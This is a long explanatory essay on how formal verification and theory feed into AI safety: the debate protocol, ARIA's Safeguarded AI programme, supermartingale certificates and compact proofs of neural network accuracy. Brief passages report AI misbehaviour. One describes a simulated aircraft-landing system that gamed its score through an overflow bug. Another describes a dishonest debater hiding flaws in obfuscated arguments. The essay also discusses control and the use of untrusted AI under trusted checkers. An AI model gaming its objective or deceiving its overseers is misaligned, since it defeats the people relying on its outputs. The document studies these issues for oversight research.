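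Even a constant number of queries can be large. With *K* = 1 and the constants in the published protocol, the judge draws about 20 million samples at the disputed step (assuming the paper's logarithm is natural). The theorem's point is that this number doesn't depend on the plan's length, so it would be the same for a plan with a billion steps, but nobody would run the protocol in this form. Constants in such proofs are often far from the best possible.

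### What the Lean proof covers

Irving also formalised the main theorem in Lean. In his code, a computation can access an oracle only by querying it, so Lean can count the queries each participant makes. Lean checks that the honest strategies win as often as the theorem claims, and it checks how many queries they need.

According to *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*, an entry in Lean's package index, Reservoir, the formal version of the debate protocol counts only oracle queries as time and leaves out memory use. It also replaces the debaters' joint random draw with an outside source of randomness, so Lean has not checked that part of the protocol. Some constants differ from the published ones, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues advise readers to trust the Lean constants when in doubt.

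The larger assumptions are outside any proof assistant's reach.

- The debaters must be able to predict human judgement very accurately, because the theorem gives them the same oracle as the judge.
- Human judgement may vary but must not be systematically wrong. The paper leaves open what happens when the oracle gives wrong answers to some of the questions.
- The argument must be one that people could have checked in full, given enough time.
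- Training must actually produce debaters that play the honest strategy well.

The theorem is about a game, and experiments are needed to find out whether trained neural networks play it well. This matters most after training, because people no longer take part and developers would trust A's output unless B objects.

The third assumption excludes some of the cases that worry debate researchers most. Beth Barnes and Christiano described the "obfuscated arguments problem", in which a dishonest debater makes a long argument whose flaw is too hard for its opponent to find. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) later introduced a different protocol to address this problem.

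This research required complexity theory but not Lean. Brown-Cohen and colleagues state that the formalization was "primarily to learn Lean 4", and they also give an ordinary written proof. In *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result*, Irving (2023) called the theorem "fairly simple" and the paper "just a baby step", though he noted that the basic definitions would now be ready for later results. The work on debate is therefore good evidence that theoretical training transfers to alignment, but weak evidence that alignment needs proof engineers.

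### The 2021 dispute over verification careers

*High Impact Careers in Formal Verification*, a 2021 post by Quinn Dougherty, questioned whether the field needs altruists. Dougherty asked whether people who build verification tools and want to reduce existential risk, the risk that AI causes human extinction or a comparable permanent disaster, should expect to do any good in AI safety. He had reasons to hope for an encouraging answer, since he enjoyed proof assistants, had read two volumes of the textbook *Software Foundations* and had written small mathematical libraries in Coq. But he put between two thirds and three quarters of his probability on "no".

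The first obstacle Dougherty saw was the specification. If disaster comes from the combined effect of many systems that each pursue slightly the wrong goal, programs with fewer errors may not prevent it. He challenged advocates of verification to describe a disaster that would depend on whether somebody had certified a program. He also looked for a way to apply verification to the ideas in Stuart Russell's book *Human Compatible*, which calls for "provably beneficial" AI. Russell wants machines that have the sole objective of satisfying human preferences, start out uncertain what those preferences are, and learn about them from human behaviour. Dougherty thought these principles might one day support a formal definition of "beneficial", but were far too imprecise for a verification expert to work with.

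Dougherty was even more doubtful that anyone would use the results. In a story set in 2045, researchers solved alignment in theory in 2035, and companies rushed out products based on the solution. A verification expert published a complete formal specification in 2043, but by then careless versions were all over the economy, and nobody rebuilt them. Dougherty quoted Tony Hoare, a pioneer of formal methods, who admitted in 1995 that the world "does not suffer significantly" from the kind of problem his research was meant to solve.

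One commenter had a good answer to Hoare. Most people who use software are not trying to break it, so an error in a rare case seldom matters, but a learning system will exploit any gap between what its designers wanted and what they programmed. The commenter recalled a system trained to land aircraft on a carrier in simulation. It learned to crash into the deck at very high speed because of an overflow error, in which a number grows too large for the space the program gives it. Proving that the scoring code could not overflow would have prevented this, without requiring a definition of "safe". The commenter was still mildly pessimistic about verification as a career.

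One commenter had moved from machine learning for formal verification to alignment, much as Irving had. They thought most altruists who would be good at verification would also be nearly good enough at alignment, and would do more good by working on it directly. On this view, recruiting them for verification could even do harm by taking them away from better work.

Leike's career fits the argument, though he needed a doctorate and a change of methods to move from termination proofs to human feedback. "Nearly good enough" can mean years of retraining. The commenter also said the advice might change once many more people worked on alignment theory. By 2026, AI companies had enough safety researchers that Irving told Reed (2026), in an interview for the 80,000 Hours podcast, that many of them should leave for governments, though he did not suggest that they take up verification.

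Rohin Shah, who would later lead the work on goal misgeneralization, objected that people who want proofs about AI can write ordinary mathematics, which is more abstract and takes much less effort than formal verification. Verification catches bugs in the implementation of an idea, and he did not think such bugs were the core of the problem. The debate paper somewhat supports his view, since its theorem could have been published without Lean. The carrier landing counts against it, because the bug there was in the code that defined the system's objective.

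### Writing specifications without proving them

Some commenters on *High Impact Careers in Formal Verification* cared more about the habit of writing things down precisely than about proofs. A researcher who worked on advanced testing tools argued that writing safety properties in code is useful even if nobody proves them, because it forces people to clarify what they mean and lets a computer search for counterexamples. This researcher's tools were also easy enough that people used them.

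Another commenter replied that AI safety does not have such clean properties, and preferred to train a model of what people consider safe, accept that it will be imperfect, and test AI systems against it. Leike's reward predictor is such a model, and the spider in Hero shows how one can be imperfect. The testing researcher liked the idea but maintained that some properties are clean, mostly at the level of implementation, such as "every number in this layer should always be finite". A network that breaks this rule is not working as its designers expect, though satisfying it does not make a network safe.

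Some industrial experience supports the emphasis on writing specifications. The commenter who answered Hoare cited the computer scientist Leslie Lamport's suggestion that most of the value of formal methods comes from getting programmers to write specifications at all. Amazon's engineers write specifications in TLA+ and use a model checker to look for design faults such as deadlocks, in which parts of a system wait for each other forever. They do not use these tools to prove that the finished code follows the design. Christiano, whom Dougherty cites, similarly wrote that working out what an AI component should satisfy seemed relevant to alignment, but that he was less excited about better ways to prove that it does.

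Zac Hatfield-Dodds, whom Dougherty thanks for help with the review, later gave the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. Despite the title, he told his audience that he likes formal verification and thinks a new field should try a portfolio of approaches. He objected to papers that claim too much for formal verification.

One participant with a formal methods background was more optimistic, and found the open problems of AI safety particularly well suited to formal methods. But this participant wanted the program and its proof developed together by hand, without the theorem provers Dougherty was asking about. The dispute was thus least encouraging for people who build proof assistants and most encouraging for people who can state precisely what a system should do, and a formal methods degree teaches both skills.

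Dougherty has since become less sure of his position. Two years after the review he published a shorter version of the argument, and a year later he called that version "too punchy and even superficial" and said his current opinion was too confused and nuanced to write about. In the meantime he had begun to organise for people who want to apply formal methods to AI safety, which suggests he was not confident that the approach leads nowhere. 80,000 Hours is also tentative. It describes the career as potentially promising, but says it has not looked into it much and links to the pushback.

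### Open calls for theorists

A verification researcher who agrees with the critics no longer has to find a way into alignment alone, as Leike did. AISI's Alignment Project funds research on alignment and on control (limiting the damage a misaligned system can do). Irving announced more than £15 million for it from governments, companies and philanthropists, and argued that the field needs more independent ideas and expertise. He later reported over 800 applications from 42 countries. The Future of Life Institute's 2015 competition drew fewer than 300. About 100 of the Alignment Project's applications were very promising, and the project was £13–17 million short of what it needed to fund them.

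This invitation is broader than the provable safety agenda's, since applicants need not believe that anyone will ever verify a whole AI system. Irving's totals do not show how many applicants came from verification or programming languages. But if about 100 good proposals were competing for too little money, the field was then shorter of money than of people, the reverse of what Leike had seen in 2018. Recruiting another researcher adds less when good applicants already go unfunded.

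Irving has since left AISI to co-found Resolution, a nonprofit that plans to hire mathematicians, physicists and computer scientists for theoretical and small-scale experimental work. He told Reed that he distrusts experiments alone, and gave an example from DeepMind, where he worked on Sparrow, a language model trained to answer factual questions without saying anything racist. When his team also trained it to write poetry, it still answered factual questions inoffensively but would also write horrible racist poems. He expects a bigger change of this kind when AI systems surpass the people who supervise them, and no experiment on today's models can show what that change will be.

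Resolution's theorists might show that one family of training methods works and another runs into a fundamental obstacle. Companies would then know which methods to abandon, even if no one had proved an AI system safe. Irving also expects theory to be unusually easy to automate, because AI models can propose conjectures, look for counterexamples and check proofs. He returned to theory for much the same reason that Leike left it, in that each chose the tools he thought would bring progress soonest.

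Timing matters more now than it did for Irving or Leike. Irving thinks superintelligence could arrive within two to three years, though he allows that it might take ten or twenty. Leike took about five years to get from first reading about AI safety to experiments with human feedback. If Irving's shorter estimate is right, a verification researcher who starts today doesn't have five years to retrain, and will be most useful on a project that uses what they already know.

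## ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

Verification researchers who have no time to retrain need funding for work that uses the skills they already have. ARIA, the British government's research agency, began offering it in 2024, when it launched Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme under David Dalrymple. ARIA budgeted up to £3.5 million for a single year of theory and ended up funding 22 projects, some in branches of mathematics that had never had much to do with AI. By comparison, the Future of Life Institute's 2015 competition gave three verification specialists less than $350,000 between them.

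### What the theory call asked for

Dalrymple's plan had the three parts of the provable safety agenda: a world model, a specification and a verifier. Powerful AI would reach the public only through a "gatekeeper" that could supply a proof of safety. Building a gatekeeper first required a language for writing down the models, specifications and proofs. ARIA's call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (April 2024), asked theorists to design that language.

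Modelling a power grid, for example, requires several kinds of mathematics. Engineers describe a transmission line with differential equations, which track quantities that change continuously. But switches jump between a few fixed positions, demand varies at random, and the controller may be a neural network. Specialists in one kind of mathematics often don't know the others. In its call, ARIA treated this fragmentation as part of the problem. It wanted a language in which people could write all of these models, join them together and check claims about the whole.

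The language also had to distinguish a known probability, such as a one-third chance that demand will rise, from an unknown probability that lies somewhere in a range, such as between a quarter and a third. The second kind describes a set of probabilities, and a system would count as safe only if the chance of harm stayed below an agreed limit for every probability in the set.

The theorists were to produce one final document, a dissertation-length definition of the language, which other teams would implement in software. The call compares the best outcome to Edgar Codd's 1970 relational model, the theory behind the database language SQL.

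Very little in the call required an interest in AI safety. Applicants did not have to know all the concepts on ARIA's long list, and none of the selection criteria concerned their views on AI risk. But they had to state their problem precisely enough that someone could, in principle, write its success criteria in a proof assistant such as Lean.

ARIA required applicants to explain how their problem differed from what they would have researched without ARIA, which bears directly on counterfactual value. MIRI, by contrast, had let Edward Kmett continue designing the language he was already working on. ARIA's requirement makes sense for any funder that wants to change what people work on, though applicants wrote the answers themselves and had a financial stake in them.

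ARIA also encouraged groups to commit most of their working hours, and offered to explore paying for more than 80% of a senior academic's time. The teams would meet every quarter and rate one another in a confidential survey twice a year. According to the call, these ratings and the other measures of collaboration were an attempt to approximate each team's Shapley value, which is the amount a team adds to the group, averaged over every order in which the teams could have joined.

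Shapley value differs from counterfactual value. If either of two theorists could solve a problem alone, removing one changes nothing, so each has a counterfactual value of zero but a Shapley value of one half. Shapley value is a fair way to divide credit and gives teams a reason to help each other, but a funder cannot use it to determine whether both theorists were needed.

### The 22 projects

ARIA expected to make 10 to 16 awards and made 22. It estimated a further £1.9 million for a second year, which would bring theory to £5.4 million, or about 9% of the programme. These sums are budgets, and ARIA's actual spending on theory may differ.

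The University of Oxford's *ARIA-funded research projects set to facilitate advancements in AI* lists three awards: £682,000 for Sam Staton, £234,000 for Alessandro Abate and £85,000 for Nobuko Yoshida. If ARIA kept to its first-year ceiling and these awards all came out of it, the other 19 projects averaged about £130,000 each, which might pay for one researcher for a year.

The table groups the projects by main subject, based on their descriptions on ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, which introduces the theory teams. The grouping is approximate because several of the programming-languages projects also use category theory.

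| Main subject | Projects | Leads |
|---|---|---|
| Category theory | 9 | Bonchi; Capucci; Corfield; Gambino; Hadzihasanovic; Myers; Sobocinski; Staton; Zanasi |
| Verification of probabilistic or neural systems | 5 | Abate; Calinescu; Giacobbe; Gogioso; Komendantskaya and Atkey |
| Probabilistic programming and type theory | 3 | Kammar; Master and Mihejevs; Rajani and Orchard |
| Concurrency and the logic of state-based systems | 3 | Kavvos; Silva; Yoshida |
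| Learning theory and complex systems | 2 | Kosoy; Rosas |

Category theory studies mathematical structures through the ways they map onto one another and combine, so it is well suited to a language that has to join models from different fields. Many of the projects use string diagrams, which are drawings of boxes and wires that each have an exact mathematical meaning. Concurrency is the study of systems whose parts run at the same time.

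Half of the 22 descriptions, not counting their titles, do not mention AI, machine learning or neural networks. Nicola Gambino's is about open problems concerning profunctors, which relate one category to another. This is appropriate because the call asked for foundations, but it means that a mathematician could join the programme and do good work without taking up AI safety in a way colleagues would notice.

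### Eight of the leads

Eight of the leads give some idea of how far ARIA moved researchers towards AI safety. They are a sample rather than a survey, and they lean towards researchers whose work suits the programme, because their papers come up in the programme's own documents.

Vanessa Kosoy was already an AI safety researcher, so ARIA funded her without having to recruit her into the field. Her project, at the Association of Long Term Existence and Resilience, develops a theory of how an agent can learn when its hypotheses describe only part of the world. Of the 22 project descriptions, only hers mentions AI systems that may reach or surpass human-level intelligence.

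Abate, Mirco Giacobbe and Ekaterina Komendantskaya were already verifying systems that learn. *Safeguarded AI*, the programme thesis Nora Ammann published in May 2026 after succeeding Dalrymple as director, cites a 2021 paper in which Abate, Giacobbe and two colleagues constructed neural networks that serve as proofs of stability. It also cites a 2024 paper by Giacobbe and others on neural model checking, which came out within months of the award and so probably owes little to it. Komendantskaya and her co-lead Robert Atkey describe the literature on verified machine learning as both saturated and fragmented, which suggests they know it well. The grant probably let these researchers continue the same work, faster or in more general form. André Platzer's 2015 grant had much the same effect.

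The other four seem to have come from outside both fields. The best evidence of a change of direction is a joint paper that Matteo Capucci and David Jaz Myers published in April 2026. Both are category theorists, and they lead separate projects on an abstract theory of how systems fit together. Their paper is about Lyapunov functions, which engineers use to prove that a system settles into a stable state. It combines such proofs across components, where each component's proof assumes that its neighbours behave as specified. ARIA had hoped that category theorists would take up roughly this kind of work on safety certificates. Capucci had also joined Komendantskaya's team, which gave him verification specialists to talk to.

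Yoshida works on session types, which force each part of a distributed program to follow an agreed communication protocol. For ARIA she proposed a probabilistic version for autonomous components that behave unpredictably. She then moved further into AI than most of the eight. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) reports that she and Dave Parker won a second ARIA project, which uses Parker's field, probabilistic model checking, to give guarantees for AI systems that manage business processes. Gambino, the last of the eight, shows the least sign of changing research direction, since ARIA says his project builds on his team's earlier work.

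Few of the recruits have publicly explained why they joined. Yoshida and Parker said that ARIA was "creating space to explore rigorous, formal approaches to AI safety". Thomas Morstyn, a power-systems engineer who leads another of ARIA's applied projects at Oxford, said that grid operators would not adopt a promising kind of AI without safety guarantees, and that he wanted to remove this obstacle. People who have just won a grant can be expected to speak well of its purpose, but Morstyn's reason is believable and has nothing to do with superintelligence.

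### How a supermartingale certificate works

Giacobbe's project with Abate and Diptarko Roy is about supermartingale certificates. A supermartingale is a random quantity whose expected value after the next step is never higher than its current value. If such a quantity is large wherever the system is in danger, a low starting value proves that danger is unlikely.

A machine's state is a whole number from 0 to 10. At each step the state goes up by one with probability 1/3 and down by one with probability 2/3. The machine stops for good at 0, and 10 is unsafe. If the state is now 4, what is the chance that it ever reaches 10?

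A tester could simulate the machine thousands of times and count the failures, which would give an estimate. A certificate gives a limit. Here is one:

V(*x*) = 2^(*x* − 10)

V equals 1 at the unsafe state and halves with every step away from it. From any state between 1 and 9, a step up doubles V and a step down halves it, so its expected next value is

(1/3) × 2V(*x*) + (2/3) × V(*x*)/2 = V(*x*)

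At 0 the machine stays put and V stays the same. So V never rises on average, and since V(4) = 2^(−6) = 1/64, its average at any later time is at most 1/64.

Suppose the machine stays at 10 once it gets there, and let *p* be the probability that it has reached 10 by a given step. V is 1 if it has and at least 0 otherwise, so the average of V is at least *p*. Therefore *p* is at most 1/64, or about 1.6%. This holds for any number of steps, so the chance of ever reaching 10 is also at most 1/64.

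This machine is simple enough to solve exactly. It is certain to finish at either 0 or 10, V(0) is 1/1024, and the average of V stays at exactly 1/64 throughout. Hence

*p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 1/1024 = 1/64

and *p* = 15/1023, or about 1.47%. The certificate overstates the risk slightly because it counts V as 0 whenever the machine finishes safely.

The method is attractive for systems with too many paths to explore, because a checker only has to look one step ahead from each state instead of following every possible path.

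The same V also covers uncertainty about the model. If the machine moves up with probability *u* instead of 1/3, the expected next value of V is V(*x*) × (1 + 3*u*)/2, which is no higher than V(*x*) when *u* is at most 1/3. One certificate therefore proves the 1/64 limit for every such machine, even if *u* changes from step to step. ARIA's call asked for guarantees of this kind.

If *u* is really 0.4, though, V rises by 10% per step on average and the certificate guarantees nothing. The true risk from state 4 is about 7%, more than four times the limit. The error would be in the measurement of *u*, not in the proof, so a better theorem-prover would not have helped.

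Guessing V takes some luck or experience even for this machine, and nobody could guess it for a power grid run by a neural network. Researchers instead train a second neural network to act as V. A solver then searches for states where the rule fails, and any it finds go into the next round of training. Ammann finds the approach attractive because a certificate is far easier to check than to find. Even an unreliable AI system can do the searching, because a small trusted checker has to accept the result.

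"Never reach 10" is one of the simplest properties to prove things about. To prove that the machine eventually finishes, a researcher needs a different quantity, one that falls by some fixed amount per step on average. The state number works here because it falls by 1/3 per step on average, so from state 4 the machine finishes within 12 steps on average. Such a quantity is the probabilistic counterpart of the ranking functions in Jan Leike's termination proofs, which had to fall on every pass of the loop. Giacobbe's project aims to develop a general theory for temporal logic, which can combine the two kinds of property without any time limit, as in "whenever the alarm sounds, the pump eventually stops, and until then the valve stays shut". The theory is meant to include every existing supermartingale certificate as a special case.

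### The change of course

ARIA had planned to give £18 million to one non-profit organisation, which would work with the theorists by training AI systems to write world models and find proofs in the new language. It paid a handful of teams to spend three and a half months preparing proposals and set 1 October 2025 as the deadline for the final round, but Dalrymple then dropped the whole track.

He explained why in a November interview, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). Every frontier model of the past year had been more capable than he expected, and he now thought that many of the abilities he had planned to pay for would soon arrive by default. Even before the cancellation, he had thought it more likely than not that no team would win. His account suggests he made the decision around the deadline, well before ARIA published the interview.

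ARIA moved the £18 million to what it now calls tooling, which includes the theory projects, the software that will implement them and the interfaces through which people will use it. The 2026 thesis does not say how much of the money goes to theory. It focuses mostly on a new kind of proof software, designed for many AI agents working at once. In one part of the design, a database accepts a new theorem only if it comes with a valid proof, so everything stored there is true, assuming that the checker and its axioms are sound. This work draws more on expertise in proof assistants and programming languages than on category theory topics such as profunctors.

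Another reason Ammann gives for the change is that an international agreement to release powerful AI only through gatekeepers had come to look unlikely in the time available. *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's main page on ARIA's site, says that events had falsified the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not be made openly available. The programme would therefore try to make society better able to withstand such AI, starting with cybersecurity. ARIA cancelled the next funding round for applications such as energy and logistics but let existing projects finish. Dalrymple became a technical adviser, and Ammann, who had helped him run the programme from the start, took over.

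She set out the case for cybersecurity in SoTA Letters' *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*. AI models can now find flaws that survived decades of expert review, including a 27-year-old one in the operating system OpenBSD. The models help attackers and defenders about equally, but defenders also have to write a fix and get everyone to install it. Each fix closes only one hole, while a proof can rule out a whole class of them. The HACMS programme, which the American defence research agency DARPA ran from 2012 to 2017, produced verified helicopter flight software that expert attackers could not break. Kathleen Fisher, who led HACMS, is now ARIA's chief executive.

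The old objection to formal verification was that it took too much labour. Verifying the seL4 operating-system kernel, for example, took about 27 person-years. Ammann thinks AI has weakened this objection. She cites a 2025 benchmark of more than 12,000 specifications, on which off-the-shelf models had to write code and prove it correct. They succeeded on 27% of tasks in the hardest of three proof languages and 82% in the easiest. These figures are encouraging, but the benchmark supplied the specifications, and Ammann concedes that getting those right for a real system "remains genuinely hard".

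The new direction requires much less ambitious specifications than the old one. Dalrymple's favourite example is a verified firewall for the power grids and water systems that now send their control signals over the internet. Engineers can say exactly what a firewall should let through, but nobody could specify what a gatekeeper in charge of a superhuman AI system should allow. However, a verified firewall only protects against attackers, human or otherwise. It doesn't stop an AI system from giving harmful advice to someone who asks for it.

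### Where the theorists stand now

ARIA sought different people for its cybersecurity work rather than redeploying its theorists, and left the tooling teams' contracts and objectives unchanged. According to the programme's funding page, *Safeguarded AI*, the cybersecurity call favours teams that combine security and systems engineering, proof engineering and experience of working with AI tools. These teams work in eight-week sprints, after which a separate team attacks what they have built. ARIA has set aside £20 million for this, at roughly £2.5–3.5 million per team. A single team can receive about as much as ARIA budgeted for the first year of all the theory projects combined.

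By autumn 2026 ARIA was funding eight cybersecurity projects, ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices, and was still taking applications. Theorists could apply, and Yoshida's move into business processes shows that a senior researcher with the right collaborator can change subjects quickly. But a specialist in double categories who wants to verify a firewall would have only eight weeks to learn a great deal of engineering first.

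Meanwhile, the theory effort has shrunk. In August 2026, ARIA's list of funded teams, *Safeguarded AI*, marked seven of the 22 projects as closed and the rest as active. Eight of the nine category theory projects were still active, but four of the six on programming languages, type theory and concurrency had closed, including Yoshida's and Alexandra Silva's. Kosoy's project had also closed.

This pattern fits the thesis in which Ammann calls "categorical and diagrammatic foundations" the programme's bet. It may also mean very little, because ARIA gave no reasons, the numbers are small, and the first contracts ran only until September 2025, after which teams had to apply again. ARIA had said in its 2024 call that a second phase would concentrate on a single solution, so some of the closed projects may simply have finished. The result is still a little odd, because Ammann's list of systems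 worth verifying includes distributed protocols and concurrent algorithms, which are close to what Yoshida and Silva study.

Most of these people probably took the change calmly, because they had kept their jobs. Sixteen of the 22 projects have leads at universities. When MIRI's research failed, the programmers it had hired for that research had to find other work, whereas a professor whose ARIA project closes goes back to teaching and applying for grants. The same security also makes the recruitment less likely to last. A professor can return to pure category theory as easily as they left it, and the call's condition about "the normal course of their research" applied only while ARIA was funding them.

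Agustín Martínez Suñé, who worked on formal verification and machine learning at Oxford, is now the programme's science and technology lead. A funder needs people who can tell promising proof techniques from merely fashionable ones, and formal methods training is useful for that job whether or not anyone ever verifies a whole AI system.

The programme ends in late 2027. Ammann hopes its most important applications will come afterwards, from researchers and companies that build on its open-source tools, but she says she has not settled how those tools will be maintained. She has also left open whether there will be another call for applications in 2027. The cybersecurity teams have an easier way to keep their software maintained, because ARIA selects them partly on their plans to get it adopted, and a company may pay to maintain verified code it depends on.

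The theorists have no obvious customer of that kind. The professors among them will keep their posts and work on whatever the next funder wants. The end of the funding will matter more to the junior researchers on their teams, and to independent researchers such as Capucci and David Corfield, who have spent up to three years learning to connect abstract mathematics to safety guarantees. If nobody hires them to continue, another field will benefit from the training ARIA paid for.

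## Proof engineering applied to interpretability

ARIA's theorists mostly worked on languages in which someone might one day prove that an AI system is safe. Jason Gross, a proof engineer, instead tried to prove something directly about a trained neural network, and he and his colleagues succeeded with a very small one. He had wanted proofs to provide guarantees, but during this work he came to value them mainly as a test of whether researchers understand a network at all.

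### From Coq to neural networks

According to his CV, Gross did his doctorate at MIT from 2013 to 2021 under Adam Chlipala, a verification researcher who has since proposed ways to secure AI agents. Gross helped build Fiat Cryptography, which generates cryptographic code and a Coq proof that the code is correct. Google Chrome and most secure browser connections use this code, so it has more users than most proof engineers' work.

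Gross's thesis was about why Coq is slow. He told Daniel Filan in *40* (2025), an episode of the podcast AXRP, that one way of checking a proof would have taken more than 4,000 millennia. He had spent years studying how the computation a proof requires grows with the size of its subject, and he later studied the same question for neural networks.

Gross came to AI safety through MIRI, not through the provable safety agenda. At a MIRI workshop in June 2015, he began the formalisation of Löb's theorem in his code repository *lob* with help from Benya Fallenstein, who was also working on reflection with Ramana Kumar at the time. His *Drafts* lists a March 2016 paper on the theorem with Fallenstein and Jack Gallagher. He was a "type theory intern" at MIRI in the summer of 2019 and joined its research staff in February 2021. Nate Soares had written two months earlier that MIRI's main line of research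 had largely failed, so that research is unlikely to be why Gross joined. His job was to choose his own topics in programming-language theory and mathematics.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit founded by Paul Christiano, then paid Gross to lead a project on neural networks. In his slides for a February 2024 seminar, *Guarantees-Driven Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross reasoned that if artificial general intelligence arrived tomorrow, researchers would want to automate the work of explaining what goes on inside AI systems, and would need some reason to trust the explanations. He proposed using formal proof to provide that reason.

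He gave that talk about three months before Dalrymple and colleagues published their paper on guaranteed safe AI. MATS, a mentoring programme for new alignment researchers, later listed him as a mentor in a stream called *Provably safe AI*. He was already doing this work before the agenda could bring him students and a name for part of it.

Rajashree Agrawal, the second author of the resulting paper, had a different background. According to MATS's *Rajashree Agrawal*, she dropped out of high school in India, worked in quantitative trading and mathematics education, and, starting in 2023, tried several kinds of alignment research.

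### What a compact proof proves

Mechanistic interpretability researchers explain a neural network's behaviour by the computations inside it, but they often find it hard to tell a correct explanation from one that merely sounds right. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) turn the explanation into a proof about the model's performance and judge the explanation by how good the proof is.

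The theorem has a simple form. For a network M and some number *b*:

accuracy(M) ≥ *b*

Here accuracy means the share of all possible inputs that the network gets right. The first part of the proof is a program, C, that reads the network's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and returns *b*. The second is a mathematical argument that C never returns a number above the true accuracy, whatever the weights. The researchers write this argument once, on paper, and it covers every network of the same design. For each new network they only have to run C, so they measure the proof's length by the number of operations C performs.

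Coq users have a similar technique, proof by reflection, in which they prove once that a procedure is sound and then rely on its output. Gross's thesis had used it to generate cryptographic code.

Anyone can always prove two bounds on a network's accuracy without understanding how it works. One is that accuracy is at least 0%, which needs no computation. The other is the exact accuracy, which requires running the network on every input. Between these extremes, running a perfect network on half the inputs proves an accuracy of at least 50%. A useful explanation has to make it possible to prove a higher bound with the same computation, or the same bound with less.

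The explanation helps by letting C treat many inputs as one case. C computes what the network would do if the explanation were right, then assumes that everything the explanation leaves out does as much harm as possible. If the network would still get the answer right, C counts those inputs as correct. Otherwise it counts them as wrong, even though the real network may get them right.

### Finding the largest of four numbers

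Gross and colleagues trained networks to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each network was a single-layer transformer, the design that today's language models use with many more layers. Based on the published dimensions, each had 8,320 weights. They trained 151 copies from different random starting points, which averaged 99.92% accuracy.

There are 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible inputs, and Gross told Filan that running them all takes a minute or a minute and a half. Each extra number in the list multiplies the number of inputs by 64, so at the same speed a list of six would take about three or four days, and a list of eight more than thirty years. The team chose lists of four numbers because that was the longest length for which they could run the brute-force proof.

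They then worked out how the networks do the task. A transformer's attention mechanism gives each input item a weight, and the output depends on the weighted average of the items. In these networks, larger numbers get more weight. Each step up, from 39 to 40 for example, multiplies the weight by about 3.4, so a number larger by five gets nearly 500 times as much. The network then copies whatever it attends to. Copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but only one list in roughly 7,000 consists entirely of numbers that small.

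The first shortcut needs only part of this account. In the list [3, 17, 40, 25], the last number has a special role because the network reads its answer from the last position. The largest number is 40, which leaves 3 and 17 as distractors. Since attention takes a weighted average, two different distractors cannot do more harm together than two copies of the worse one. So C can check [3, 3, 40, 25], [17, 17, 40, 25] and a few similar lists, and if the network gets all of those right, it must get the original right too.

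C therefore only has to consider combinations of a largest number, a last number and one distractor. There are at most 64³ = 262,144 of these, however long the list is, though each takes slightly more work when the list is longer. Gross and colleagues call this the cubic proof. C also multiplies out the network's matrices once and reuses the results, which saves much more work. In total, the cubic proof takes about four million times fewer operations than brute force and still guarantees an accuracy of 95.3%.

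Shorter proofs cannot even list the 262,144 combinations, so they have to use the rest of the explanation, including the fact that the last number barely affects where the network attends. C groups all distractors well below the largest number and makes a worst-case assumption about the group instead of checking each one.

| Proof | Operations (estimated) | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
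| Brute force | 2^47, about 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Cubic | 2^25, about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | 2^21, about 2 million | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, without the "mean+diff trick" | 2^21 | 34.9% |
| Simplified attention | 2^22, about 4 million | 67.5% |
| Quadratic attention and direct path | 2^21 | 28.3% |

The team tried 102 proof strategies: brute force, the cubic proof and 100 variations on the shorter ones. They also tested the approach on 604 more networks with lists of varying length. The last two proofs in the table would need relatively less computation as the range of numbers grew, but at this size they need no less than the ordinary sub-cubic proof and give weaker guarantees.

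The "mean+diff trick" doubles a guarantee without any extra operations. Suppose the network's margin of safety is the sum of two quantities. When *y* is 1 they are 10 and 0, and when *y* is 2 they are 0 and 10, so the sum is always 10. A proof that minimizes each quantity separately gets 0 + 0 = 0, because it uses *y* = 2 for the first and *y* = 1 for the second. If the second quantity depends mostly on *y*, a proof can instead add that quantity's average for each *y* to the first quantity before taking the minimum, and so recover the 10.

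Knowing that the trick will work requires understanding the network well enough to know which quantities hardly vary. But the trick doesn't change the network, so a poor guarantee can mean either that the explanation is poor or that the person writing the proof hasn't found the right inequality.

### Whether shorter proofs mean better understanding

Gross and colleagues tested the link between proof length and understanding by counting "unexplained dimensions", the quantities that someone who accepts the explanation still has to look up in the network. Brute force leaves about a billion (2^30), one for each of the 64 possible outputs on each input. The cubic proof leaves about 16,000, and the shorter ones leave between 4,000 and 8,000. Shorter proofs tended to leave fewer unexplained dimensions, but this correlation partly follows from the method, because a proof has to compute whatever its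 explanation doesn't cover.

A comparison between networks is more convincing. Among the 151 networks, the same proof strategy gave better guarantees for those that fitted the simple account of attention more closely. For the strategy with the clearest trend, the fit accounted for 41% of the variation in the guarantees. Each strategy's proof is the same length for every network, so the guarantee does seem to measure how accurate the explanation is.

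The team also admitted that the proofs "did not lead to qualitatively novel insights". They had used ordinary methods to work out how the networks operate, then used the proofs to evaluate that work.

### Why small errors add up

In these networks, the pattern "attend to larger numbers" is about 620 times as strong as the next strongest pattern in the attention matrix. Deleting the part of attention that depends on position raises average accuracy slightly, from 99.92% to 99.93%. Most interpretability researchers would ignore such leftovers as noise, but a proof has to establish that they are harmless.

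The attention matrix is the product of four smaller matrices, and the proofs that take the least compute avoid multiplying them out. Suppose the leftover part of each consists of random entries, each either +1 or −1. The inner dimensions are all 32, so an entry in the product is the sum of 32 × 32 × 32 = 32,768 terms. Most of these cancel, so the total is typically around 180 in magnitude. But a proof that uses only the size of the entries has to allow for a total of 32,768. In the real networks, bounding each matrix separately overstated the error by orders of magnitude, which made the guarantee worthless.

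Filan asked what is wrong with multiplying the matrices. Gross agreed that this is feasible, even in large networks. But larger networks also have non-linear steps between their matrices, such as neurons that switch on only above some threshold. The proof then has to cover every combination of neurons being on or off, which soon takes as much computation as running the network on every input. Gross compared the problem to explaining how a person grows. A biologist who describes the growth processes has given a real explanation, but to prove that the person will grow, they would also have to rule out every poison in the body.

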